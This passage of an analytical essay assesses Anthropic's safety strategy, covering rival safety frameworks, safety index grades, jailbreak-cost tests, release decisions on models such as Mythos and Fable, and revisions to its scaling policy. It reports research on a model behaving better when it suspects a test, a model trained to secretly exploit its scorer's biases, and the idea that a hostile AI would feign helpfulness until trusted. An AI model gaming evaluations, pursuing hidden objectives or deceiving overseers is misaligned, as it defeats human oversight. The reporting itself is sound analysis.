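Karnofsky said he would "have egg on my face" if the other developers turned out to secretly want to slow down. A year later David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, welcomed chief executives' "recent gestures towards coordinating a pause or slowdown" in a comment for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Executives can make such gestures without slowing down, so this hardly refutes Karnofsky, but his account gave little reason to expect them.

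The phrase "coming anyway" also leaves out when powerful AI will arrive. Even if its arrival is certain, one more strong competitor could bring it a year sooner. Karnofsky concedes that progress would slow somewhat if people like him stopped working on it. So he is in effect defending the claim that the delay would be too short to justify what they would give up by stopping, and nobody can settle that without some idea of how valuable a month of delay is.

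### What frontier models are needed for

"Core Views" gave three reasons for Anthropic to study frontier models. Some dangers and remedies may appear only in those models. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. Finally, if future models prove very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably come only from work on large models.

Three pieces of the company's research from 2025 bear these reasons out to different degrees.

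The best example concerns a model's awareness of being tested. When Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025, the model often remarked that the situation looked like a test. Researchers found the internal activity that represented this suspicion and suppressed it, and in some of the experiments the model then behaved worse. If a model behaves better because it suspects a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in actual use. Researchers could hardly have studied this in a model too weak to notice a test, and they couldn't have run the experiment without access to the model's internals.

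In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to secretly exploit the known biases of the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to identify this aim. The three teams that could inspect the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. The result is a good argument for letting investigators look inside a model, but a weaker one for owning one of the best models in the world.

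The third example, which Karnofsky also cites, is a defence called Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate models, trained on examples generated from written rules, that screen what users ask and what Claude answers. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. In Anthropic's automated tests, they cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% but required about 24% more computation. The defence matters most on a model capable enough to help somebody make a weapon, though engineers could have built a first version around a weaker model. According to Karnofsky, the hard part is making it cheap enough for other companies to adopt easily.

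Some safety research needs very capable models, and more of it needs inside access. Neither requires the researchers' employer to have built the model, since a developer could open its systems to outsiders or a government could oblige it to. Defenders can reply that developers seldom give outsiders this much access, and that findings reach the product faster when researchers work alongside its engineers. Anthropic made the second point in 2023, and warned that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems "far behind the frontier". That is a good reason not to fall far behind, but it is little evidence that a company content to be six months behind would learn much less.

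Safety research can also speed up the race. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the method, and OpenAI later used it to turn a raw text predictor into ChatGPT. Anthropic insisted in "Core Views" that RLHF was safety research, since later techniques build on it. Karnofsky mentions people who draw the opposite conclusion from its popularity, but he declines to get into what he calls a big debate. Both views could be right, because a technique that makes a model do what people want makes it both safer and easier to sell.

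It is less clear whether any of this work would prevent the disaster the founders fear. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute called the classifiers and several other industry efforts "constructive attempts", but judged them "entirely inadequate" to the danger of losing control of AI, objecting that "detection is not prevention". Carlsmith, who spent much of a year writing up the most promising plan he could find, thinks neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate one. He says the plan comes down to getting lucky, or getting AI systems to solve the problem before they are too powerful to trust.

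### Whether rivals follow

Karnofsky describes three ways in which a leading company can make AI safer beyond its own products. It can develop safety measures so cheap that competitors have little excuse for not copying them. It can attract good staff by behaving responsibly, which puts pressure on competitors to behave responsibly too. And it can publicly share what it learns from its models, which helps even if no competitor changes anything. The first two make up the "race to the top".

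In *Anthropic*, a page of notes written in April 2023 about "Core Views", Andy Matuschak asked whether other laboratories would pay any attention to safety work the company published, and why they would. He complained that the company had not discussed this at all, and he was right. There is now some evidence on the question.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks describing the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's came out three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind's the following spring. The adoption of these frameworks is the best single fact in favour of the race to the top, and the order of events is consistent with it.

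Pressures common to all the developers may also explain why they adopted similar policies. Before an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to set out such policies. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish them. Anthropic had also written its policy in consultation with the non-profit now called METR, which tests AI models and was recommending the approach to other developers. More recently, the institute's researchers noted that five leading companies, including Anthropic, had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

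These explanations overlap. Anthropic's policy staff were promoting such frameworks to British and American officials in 2023, so part of the government pressure may have come from Anthropic. The company could also point to a working example, which must have made it harder for anyone to tell a minister that such frameworks were impossible. Anthropic probably made the frameworks appear earlier and look more alike, but most large developers would probably have adopted something similar even without it once governments took an interest. The company also has some claim to have improved public policy, since laws now require what a few companies first did voluntarily. Critics had feared that voluntary policies would instead give legislators an excuse to wait.

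Safeguards are also a harder test of imitation than a written framework, because they cost money to run. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research group FAR.AI in July 2026, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood the attacks, but those from Google and xAI could each be jailbroken for under $300.

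About eighteen months after Anthropic publicly described its classifiers, one of its three competitors in the test had comparable protection, whether or not it got the idea from Anthropic, and two did not. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences some developers already use, so the other companies did not need to invent anything to meet it. In July 2026, Google and xAI were counterexamples to Karnofsky's theory that competitors will adopt a safety measure once somebody has made it practical.

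Companies can also copy each other in weakening their safety promises. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic deserves credit when rivals copy its promises, it presumably deserves some blame when promises weaken across the industry. It deserves less credit and less blame if governments and competition explain why companies adopted these promises and later weakened them.

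### How Anthropic compares

The institute is a non-profit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, so it has no obvious reason to favor an AI company. For its summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. The letter grades below appear in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

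| Company | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | Jailbreak test, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5 held |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-5.6 Sol held |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 3.1 Pro broke for under $300 |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.5 broke for under $300 |

Anthropic again came first overall and led in five of the six areas. OpenAI overtook it in risk assessment by running a broader set of tests and involving outside testers more. In a race to the top, one would hope to see the lead change hands like this. The results further down the ranking are less encouraging. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh and failed, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports more recent findings that leading models differ widely in how they behave when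 they act on their own, and that openly downloadable models do worst.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades differ by about a third of a letter. Companies score well on the index mostly by having good policies, publishing them and answering questions about them, and eWeek cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. On "existential safety", the area closest to the founders' original fear, no company scored above a C-.

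These grades could be taken as support for Anthropic, because they suggest it is the best available company if somebody has to be at the frontier. But they don't show whether the world is safer with Anthropic in the race than without it, since even the most careful competitor may speed up the race by joining.

### The money

A company needs billions of dollars to train frontier models. Askell and colleagues write that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, which is "central to our mission" because it pays for research and gives the company more influence over industry norms and policy.

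Matuschak thought incentives were the biggest weakness in the company's case. He argued that its founders, funders, employees and former employees, and the organisation itself, would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". If Anthropic claimed it would resist them, he wrote, it needed to justify that at length. He also quoted Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the group that runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, who summed up the plan as "we are the good guys" and will have a say when AI gets dangerous. Habryka didn't think the plan was bound to fail, but he thought it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders. He could barely distinguish their moral character from that of the people who ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested in Anthropic before collapsing in fraud. Without that trust, he wrote, Anthropic was just "adding another player to an AI arms race".

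Claude's constitution has since acknowledged that competition and shortages of time and resources shape Anthropic's efforts to do right. But it describes these as features of a "non-ideal environment", as if the pressure came only from outside. Matuschak had argued that the strategy itself creates pressure by filling the company with people who gain when it grows.

Karnofsky replies that safety is like a tax that a company can keep very low, if it makes good decisions, while still getting "very big safety benefits". A few years earlier, he was unsure whether anyone could compete at the frontier and still put safety first, and he expected that Anthropic might become either irrelevant or just like the others. He now thinks it is doing both, but adds that "this may not last".

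This works for measures like the classifiers, which use some computing power and may even please customers, but not for expensive ones, such as giving up a lead or shelving a model for a year. Carlsmith says he is wary of any story in which Anthropic does good by acting at crippling cost to its business. That is a large concession, since some of what he hopes a frontier company might do, such as pushing for a pause at the right moment, could easily carry such a cost.

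It is also unclear how much revenue would be enough. The cost of staying at the frontier depends on what competitors spend, and they respond to Anthropic's spending, so the same reasoning could justify almost any amount of growth. A defender might reply that charities and governments have not offered a safety-minded laboratory the tens of billions of dollars it would need, and that a company that refused to earn the money would have to study other companies' models from outside.

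### Adding it up

The last step of the argument is a comparison of quantities:

S + C + P > T + H + O

Each letter stands for a change in the probability of catastrophe, compared with a world without Anthropic. On the left are the reductions:

- S: from its safety research
- C: from better conduct by its rivals
- P: from better public policy

On the right are the increases:

- T: because powerful AI arrives sooner, leaving less time to prepare
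- H: because competitors cut corners to keep up
- O: because Anthropic's own systems might cause the catastrophe, less the chance that whoever took its place would have caused one

Comparing the world with Anthropic to a world without it is difficult because, as Carlsmith points out, some of its staff would otherwise be doing safety research elsewhere and some would be improving other companies' models. "Without Anthropic" can also mean either that the company was never founded or that it closes tomorrow. Someone could think that founding it was a mistake and that closing it now would also be a mistake.

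Nobody has measured any of the six quantities. Researchers have measured things that should relate to the left-hand side, such as how often jailbreaks succeed, what an attacker has to pay and how many companies have a framework, but nobody knows how to convert these into a probability of catastrophe. They have measured even less on the right-hand side. To estimate T, someone would have to know how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of Anthropic, and what the lost time would have been worth.

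Thoughtful people could disagree about how much each month of delay would reduce the risk, and the result depends heavily on that figure. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic brings powerful AI forward by six months, and that each of those months would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. T is then 1.2 points, and the company's research and influence must reduce the risk by more than that, even before H and O are counted. If each month would have lowered the chance by only 0.02 points, T is 0.12 points, and a few good research results might offset it.

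Karnofsky's own remarks suggest that a month of delay is worth more now than it used to be. He thinks delay would have achieved little ten or twenty years ago because nobody was doing much with the time, whereas safety researchers now have dozens of concrete projects ready to start. This raises S, because Anthropic's researchers can do more, but it also makes each month that Anthropic takes away from everybody a greater loss.

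Carlsmith narrowly sides with the company. He thinks a frontier company can do good things that others can't, such as sharing evidence of frightening behaviour in its own models, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about one with it, but he is "less sure than I'd like to be". Critics who call the founders moderate accelerationists reach the opposite conclusion much more confidently. They argue that scaling up GPT and then starting a competitor each lost so much time that nothing the company did later could make up for it. The scaling of GPT happened at OpenAI, so it belongs in a judgement of the founders and not in the sum above. Starting a competitor does belong in that sum, but the critics have no better estimate of T than Carlsmith has.

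### Honest people could get this wrong

People who think the harms of such a company outweigh its benefits don't start or join it, so even if everyone judges in good faith, the staff will mostly be people who judged it favourably, including those who were too optimistic. The agreement of so many thoughtful people at Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence for the strategy than it seems. Carlsmith, who has a similar worry, lists "group-think" among the dangers of gathering so many safety researchers in one company and says he will make an effort to stay in touch with people who disagree.

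The benefits are also much easier to see from inside the company. An employee can read the new research paper, watch the jailbreak rate fall and count the companies that have copied a policy. The harms mostly happen elsewhere, for instance when a rival's managers see Claude's latest results and shorten their own testing, and Anthropic doesn't hear about those decisions. An honest employee could spend years collecting real evidence of good work and still misjudge the company's overall effect.

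Carlsmith believes in "the good intentions of Anthropic's leadership and employees", but he also thinks there is "a serious chance" that the company will cause, or do much to bring about, humanity's extinction or disempowerment. He thinks Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the AI race at some point, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for the company, has said he would want no part of an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, and whether announcing one would move governments and rivals or only make them laugh. But earlier in the same interview, he said a clever hostile AI would do best to be helpful and honest, never give anyone a reason for suspicion, and wait until people had put it in charge of everything. An AI that did this would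 not show the signs that would make him stop.

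## Whether safety has decided when and how models are released

Anthropic has several times had to choose between releasing a model that was ready, or nearly ready, and waiting. Waiting costs money when competitors bring out new models every few weeks. Both sides of the dispute cite these decisions, often the same ones. As far as anyone knows, Anthropic has never had to decide what to do about an AI that hid its intentions.

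### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but didn't offer it to the public until March 2023. "We were worried that it would kick off an arms race," Dario Amodei said on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026, and he called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive" (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026). According to NDTV's account of the interview, Anthropic lost the lead in the market as a result.

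Anthropic had given much the same account in "Core Views" in March 2023, which supports the chief executive's recollection of his restraint four years earlier. That recollection would be weak evidence on its own. In "Core Views", the company wrote that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research first, and that it began releasing the model once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. So it was already thinking about how far ahead of everyone else's its product would be, which is the same concern as the worry about an arms race.

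The sacrifice looks enormous now because ChatGPT made OpenAI the best-known AI company in the world, but what it reveals about Anthropic's motives depends on what the company expected to lose. Anthropic didn't know how successful a chatbot would be. Few people in 2022 expected ChatGPT's success, and OpenAI itself presented it as a research preview. Anthropic had no product and, as Amodei has said, no idea how it would make money.

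A company may also hold back a chatbot for ordinary reasons. Google didn't put its chatbot LaMDA on general release in 2022 either. But Google had a profitable search engine and a reputation to protect from a program that made things up, while a start-up with no customers had much less to lose. Perhaps Anthropic wasn't ready to run a service for millions of people, which would explain a delay but not why the company wrote about the gap with the state of the art.

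The delay may not have slowed anybody down. One sceptic thinks there is about a 30% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If that happened, the delay achieved less than Anthropic hoped, but that doesn't count against the company's motives.

### "Second-best" models and Claude 3

By the time Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, several people outside the company believed it had made a commitment that ruled out such a release. They thought it would train models as good as anyone's for its own research but sell only those that a competitor had already matched.

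Nobody has produced a document containing that promise. The closest written statement is in "Core Views", where Anthropic said it must try to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", and that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". A company could keep to both statements and still release the best model in the world, provided it thought about the release beforehand.

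The rest of the evidence comes from people's memories. The best testimony is from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, who says he discussed the subject with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. He came away believing that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling but "only release access to second-best models", and would wait for someone else to move before catching up. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, apparently understood the same thing. His own statement is no longer online, but others report that he earnestly believed in an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. A critic of the company says that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the early investor FTX, had the same impression. Only Branwen's account is first-hand, and it isn't fully independent of Moskovitz's, because Branwen wrote it down after Moskovitz's had become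 a talking point.

Anthropic's employees have given different answers. Some, asked at a social event, said it "was never an explicit commitment" and might have been the company's working priorities a couple of years earlier. Another, who joined in 2023 after years of close involvement with the AI safety community, said they had barely heard of the idea before Claude 3 appeared. A critic replied that a different employee had told him the understanding was widespread in 2022. The employee who joined in 2023 disputed his description of what that colleague had said.

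The early releases don't show whether safety decided what Anthropic released. Branwen points out that Claude 2, released in 2023, was substantially weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, as the supposed policy required. But a company that couldn't yet build anything better than GPT-4 would also have released a weaker model.

Claude 3 was the first real test. Anthropic announced that the largest version, Opus, outperformed its peers and that it planned "frequent updates" over the following months, but didn't mention any change of policy. Anthropic needed customers and investors, so it had a very strong commercial reason to launch, and it had no safety reason to do so at that moment. Defenders can say that companies were already racing by 2024, so one more strong model did little further harm, and that the "race to the top" needs a company at the front. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the aim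 was to show that it's "possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", which requires a product that customers want.

This position is coherent, but it reverses the earlier one, and the change was also good for revenue. In 2022 the company held back a leading model in case releasing it led rivals to speed up their own work. By 2026 it was presenting leading models as the way to get rivals to act responsibly.

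Most likely, Amodei described an intention and his listeners heard a promise. That is still a real fault, because Moskovitz was deciding whether to invest, and a founder who knows that an investor cares about a limit has some duty to tell him when it no longer applies. But it is far from proof that Amodei lied, and some later versions of the charge go beyond the evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, writes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic "once said they wouldn't work on frontier models because they were dangerous". The people who complain most about Claude 3 remember nearly the opposite, that the company would work on frontier models and keep the best ones to itself.

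### A week in February 2025

In mid-February 2025, days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due for release, Amodei received a message that senior safety staff were worried that, without the right safeguards, the model might help someone make a biological weapon. According to a Bloomberg Businessweek profile, he was also closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

The team that tests models for dangerous abilities was at a security conference in Santa Cruz. Its members shut themselves in a hotel room with outside experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and ran tests while Amodei followed by video. They offered to work without sleep and finish in 72 hours, which would have kept the launch on schedule. "If you do that, you will not do a good job," Amodei says he told them. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than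 they had feared, and Anthropic released it after a short delay that Amodei called "painful".

Amodei turned down his staff's plan for keeping to the schedule, which counts in his favor. But the two plans differed by only three or four days, and the quotations come from his own recollection. Almost any company would spend a few extra days on tests after its own experts had raised the possibility of a biological weapon, if only because its lawyers would insist. The test results were also favorable, so he never had to decide whether to shelve a finished product in the middle of a funding round.

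### The first stricter safeguards

The staff were trying to determine whether the model had reached AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The levels are numbered sets of safeguards in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), loosely based on the American rules for biological laboratories. A model at level 2 might offer instructions for a weapon, but they would be unreliable or available through a search engine. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. Anthropic would then need stronger defences against thieves copying the model and users tricking it. Until those were ready, it would have to take interim measures such as weakening the model, blocking some answers or not releasing it.

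Contrary Research's profile of Anthropic notes that the Claude 4 family, released in May 2025, was the first to require the new safeguards. Anthropic applied them to the larger model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it hadn't established this.

The safeguards used computing power and annoyed customers, since filters for dangerous biology also stop some harmless biology. They don't seem to have delayed the release. Anthropic had begun to strengthen them months earlier, and they were in place when Opus 4 came out. The profile reported that Anthropic was behind schedule with its largest models, but so were Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the lateness of Opus isn't evidence that safety delayed it.

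An undramatic launch like this one could result from a good safety policy or from one that never required more than the company could conveniently deliver. Critics lean towards the second explanation, and say that Anthropic had quietly removed strong protections against insiders from the ASL-3 standard. Still, the biological filters have remained in place, and they were among the defences that held up in FAR.AI's tests in July 2026.

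### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic's best-known decision to withhold a model from general release concerns Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical account published on 7 April, describes a model that could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, including flaws unknown to the software's makers. Defenders could use this ability to repair software, and attackers could use it to break in. The company decided "not to make it generally available" and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

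According to a footnote in the same document, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from new biological weapons would have stayed low even if everyone had had the model. The company therefore held Mythos back by choice. That makes the decision better evidence of what its leaders wanted than if a rule had required it, but it does not commit them to do the same with future models.

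The company's announcements show how access changed:

| From (2026) | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Early version of Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own staff |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, for cybersecurity only |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, after meeting security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public, with an older model answering risky requests |
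| 9 June | Mythos 5 (Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted) | The existing partners |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody, because of a US government order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access begins to return |
| Late 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists |

The first partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. The company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. Partners who used up their credits would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

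Anthropic has continued to restrict the unfiltered version. The company says on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that it created the Fable models to release the same abilities more widely, with blocks or limits in risky areas. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. More organisations can now apply for the version with fewer safeguards, and its price has fallen to less than a third of Mythos Preview's, but ordinary customers still can't buy it eight months after the first announcement.

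One change went the other way. In September 2026 Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had for the first time left the UK government's AI Security Institute out of testing before a release. In a brief session in June, the institute had made progress towards a general method of defeating Fable 5's safeguards. There may have been a legal reason to leave it out, after the summer's trouble over foreign access. If there was none, the decision is hard to reconcile with a company taking its time over safety, since letting the institute test a model requires little except time.

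### Four months, or nine weeks

Amodei put Mythos near the centre of his reply to Nathan Calvin in October 2026. He said Anthropic had held the model back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). According to a Chinese account of the same reply, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Anthropic had a Mythos-level model in February and made one public in June. The wait probably used up a good part of a lead of several months.

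The figure of four months is roughly right, but it includes time that any developer would have needed. Anthropic first used the model internally on 24 February and launched Fable 5 fifteen weeks later, on 9 June. It spent the first six of those weeks developing an early version into the final one and testing it, as it does with every model. Only the nine weeks from 7 April to 9 June clearly result from the decision to withhold the model. That is still a long time in this industry, and the public eventually got a newer model.

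Anthropic also kept using the model to speed up its own research. Restricting a product protects against criminals who might misuse it, but does nothing about the danger that most worries critics of recursive self-improvement. It may make that danger worse, because Anthropic's researchers had a tool that researchers elsewhere could not use freely.

Lifting the restriction is harder to defend than imposing it. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which "we (and, to our knowledge, all other AI developers) have yet to develop". Seven days later, Anthropic announced Fable 5 and said that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

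The two statements can be reconciled. In the first, Anthropic also said that safeguards had to be precise as well as strong, and the company gave up on precision. Its classifiers sent requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This covered most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the switch, and that outsiders paid to look for weaknesses had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all the safeguards. This is serious work that must have begun well before 2 June. But someone who read the first announcement would not have guessed that the second was a week away. In the second, the company also said its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could".

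Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from saying no existing safeguards were good enough to selling a public version. Marcus said more harshly that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and "pushed it out the door". He also took the fact that the world hadn't ended as proof that the alarm was overdone. That doesn't follow, because the people most likely to cause harm didn't have the model during those two months. The public also never got what Anthropic had called too dangerous, because the guardrails block the model's hacking abilities.

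### The government's order

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had to switch both models off for everybody. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, and said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces.

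Anthropic didn't choose the shutdown, so it gets no credit for it. It also objected to it, and Ben Thompson asks in his technology newsletter Stratechery, in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, why the company would "fight with the government doing exactly what you claim to want". Anthropic's answer is that it wants officials to be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, and that this wasn't one. That's reasonable, since the letter gave no reasons. The company also argued that applying the same standard to everybody would essentially halt new frontier models, a result some of its former allies would have welcomed.

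### Computing power and publicity

One rival explanation for the limits on Mythos Preview is that Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve it to everyone. Some evidence supports this. Amodei has said that growth in early 2026 far exceeded the company's plans, and its computing power was stretched. Mythos Preview was also expensive. Even with Fable 5, which was less than half the price, Anthropic at first included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and said it would restore it when capacity allowed.

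A shortage of computing power would explain a high price and a waiting list, but not the terms Anthropic set. A company in that position would normally sell what it had to the highest bidders, for any use. Anthropic let a bank's security team use its best model to look for flaws, but the contract barred the bank's other programmers from using it for their ordinary work. Anthropic also gave away up to $100 million worth of use. So scarcity can't be the whole reason for the decision, though it probably meant Anthropic gave up less than Amodei suggests.

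The other explanation is publicity. According to a report carried by TPI Media Group in April, awe at the technology "boosts business" and would make the company more attractive if it sold shares, which it was then rumoured to be planning. Marcus observes that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the announcement. Both are right that the company gained, and presenting one model as too dangerous to sell helps advertise the next.

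The cautious release seems to have been more than publicity, though, because the danger appears to have been real. By June, Anthropic said, its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. The count is Anthropic's own, but the partners include its competitors Google and Microsoft, which had no reason to help it exaggerate. Thompson, who sympathises with the cynics, accepts that the cautious release may have been justified.

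Thompson is more suspicious of what came with Fable 5. Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, even if it had promised them it would keep none. It said that it needed the data to catch jailbreaks, that the change carried "real costs" with customers, and that it wouldn't train models on the data. Thompson expects that it eventually will. Anthropic also secretly made Fable less effective for anyone using it to develop a competing frontier model. It said it didn't want to speed up developers who might lack adequate safeguards. After protests, it made the limit visible and had Opus 4.8 handle those requests.

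The secret limit is the most awkward episode in Anthropic's release history because there were both safety and commercial reasons for it. Thompson thinks Anthropic's leaders believe what they say, and that this is how they come to see every policy that happens to suit the business as a duty.

### What a purely commercial company would have done

A company that cared only about money would have launched Claude 3 and would gladly have hindered rivals who used Fable to compete with it. It would probably also have taken the extra days on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since the delay was short and a link to a biological weapon could have ruined the company. It is less clear whether such a company would have adopted the ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI ended up with comparable protection, while Google and xAI, in FAR.AI's tests, did not, so companies can evidently compete with or without it.

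Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude is harder to explain commercially, because a start-up with a working chatbot and no income would normally have shown it publicly, if only to impress investors. But it is unclear how much Anthropic thought it was giving up, since nobody had yet seen how much such a product could earn.

The decision to limit Mythos Preview is the one a purely commercial company would have been least likely to make. By 2026 the value of a leading model was well known, and Anthropic had customers waiting. Fear of lawsuits might have led a purely commercial company to block requests about hacking, however crudely, and start selling the model, as Anthropic did in June. But such a company would have had little reason to refuse, for the nine weeks before that, to sell its best model for ordinary work, even to the companies it trusted with access.

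## Promises to stop or slow down, and how they changed

Anthropic's leaders chose to limit access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Until that February, the company also had a written promise to stop in certain conditions, even if its leaders later preferred not to. It withdrew the promise six weeks before it announced Mythos.

A promise to stop or slow down requires no sacrifice until its conditions are nearly met, and then keeping it can make a company lose its place among the leaders. Anthropic's actions as those conditions approached are therefore better evidence of its priorities than the promise's original wording.

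### The policy of 2023

The first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set if-then rules. If a model reached a stated level of dangerous ability, which later versions call a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards working before it went further. The most developed rule, on chemical and biological weapons, required the ASL-3 safeguards. These included filters against misuse and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the filters. Anthropic (2026) says it deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about what such models could do.

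The commitment to pause gave the rules their force. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the company's promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures. Scaling includes training, so this went further than a promise not to sell a dangerous product.

Anthropic hoped the rule would act as a "forcing function" on its own staff. Filters against jailbreaks need help from people across a company, such as the engineers who run the models and the staff who handle complaints about harmless questions being blocked. Most of them are busy with other work, but they make time if the next model can't go ahead until the filters work. Holden Karnofsky, who began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after it came out and saw this effort firsthand, writes in *Responsible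 Scaling Policy v3* that the company's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the rule. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

The promise had an exception from the start. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI. The example given was "a clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless somebody stopped it, when AI would help to do so. Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened the exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and press the US government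 to act.

Within a year, the description had changed from a reckless actor to a competitor with weaker filters. Based on FAR.AI's jailbreak tests, Google and xAI could both have fitted the later description, though nobody has shown that their models exceeded Anthropic's thresholds.

Some smaller edits also made the policy easier to keep. Version 2.0 lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after Anthropic had finished one round three days late and decided that rushing made the tests worse. Version 2.1, in March 2025, made the policy stricter in one respect by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month as the first ASL-3 safeguards, and excused the company from protecting its weights against sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thinks that protecting them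 from skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. He may well be right, and Anthropic published all these changes along with a list of its own shortfalls, but it resolved the conflict between the security standard and the schedule by changing the standard.

### What version 3.0 took out and put in

Karnofsky also led the work on the replacement, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, no longer includes a promise to stop if the safeguards aren't ready. The company now keeps one list of things it plans to do regardless of what others do, and another of things it thinks every developer should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

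| What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do by itself | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
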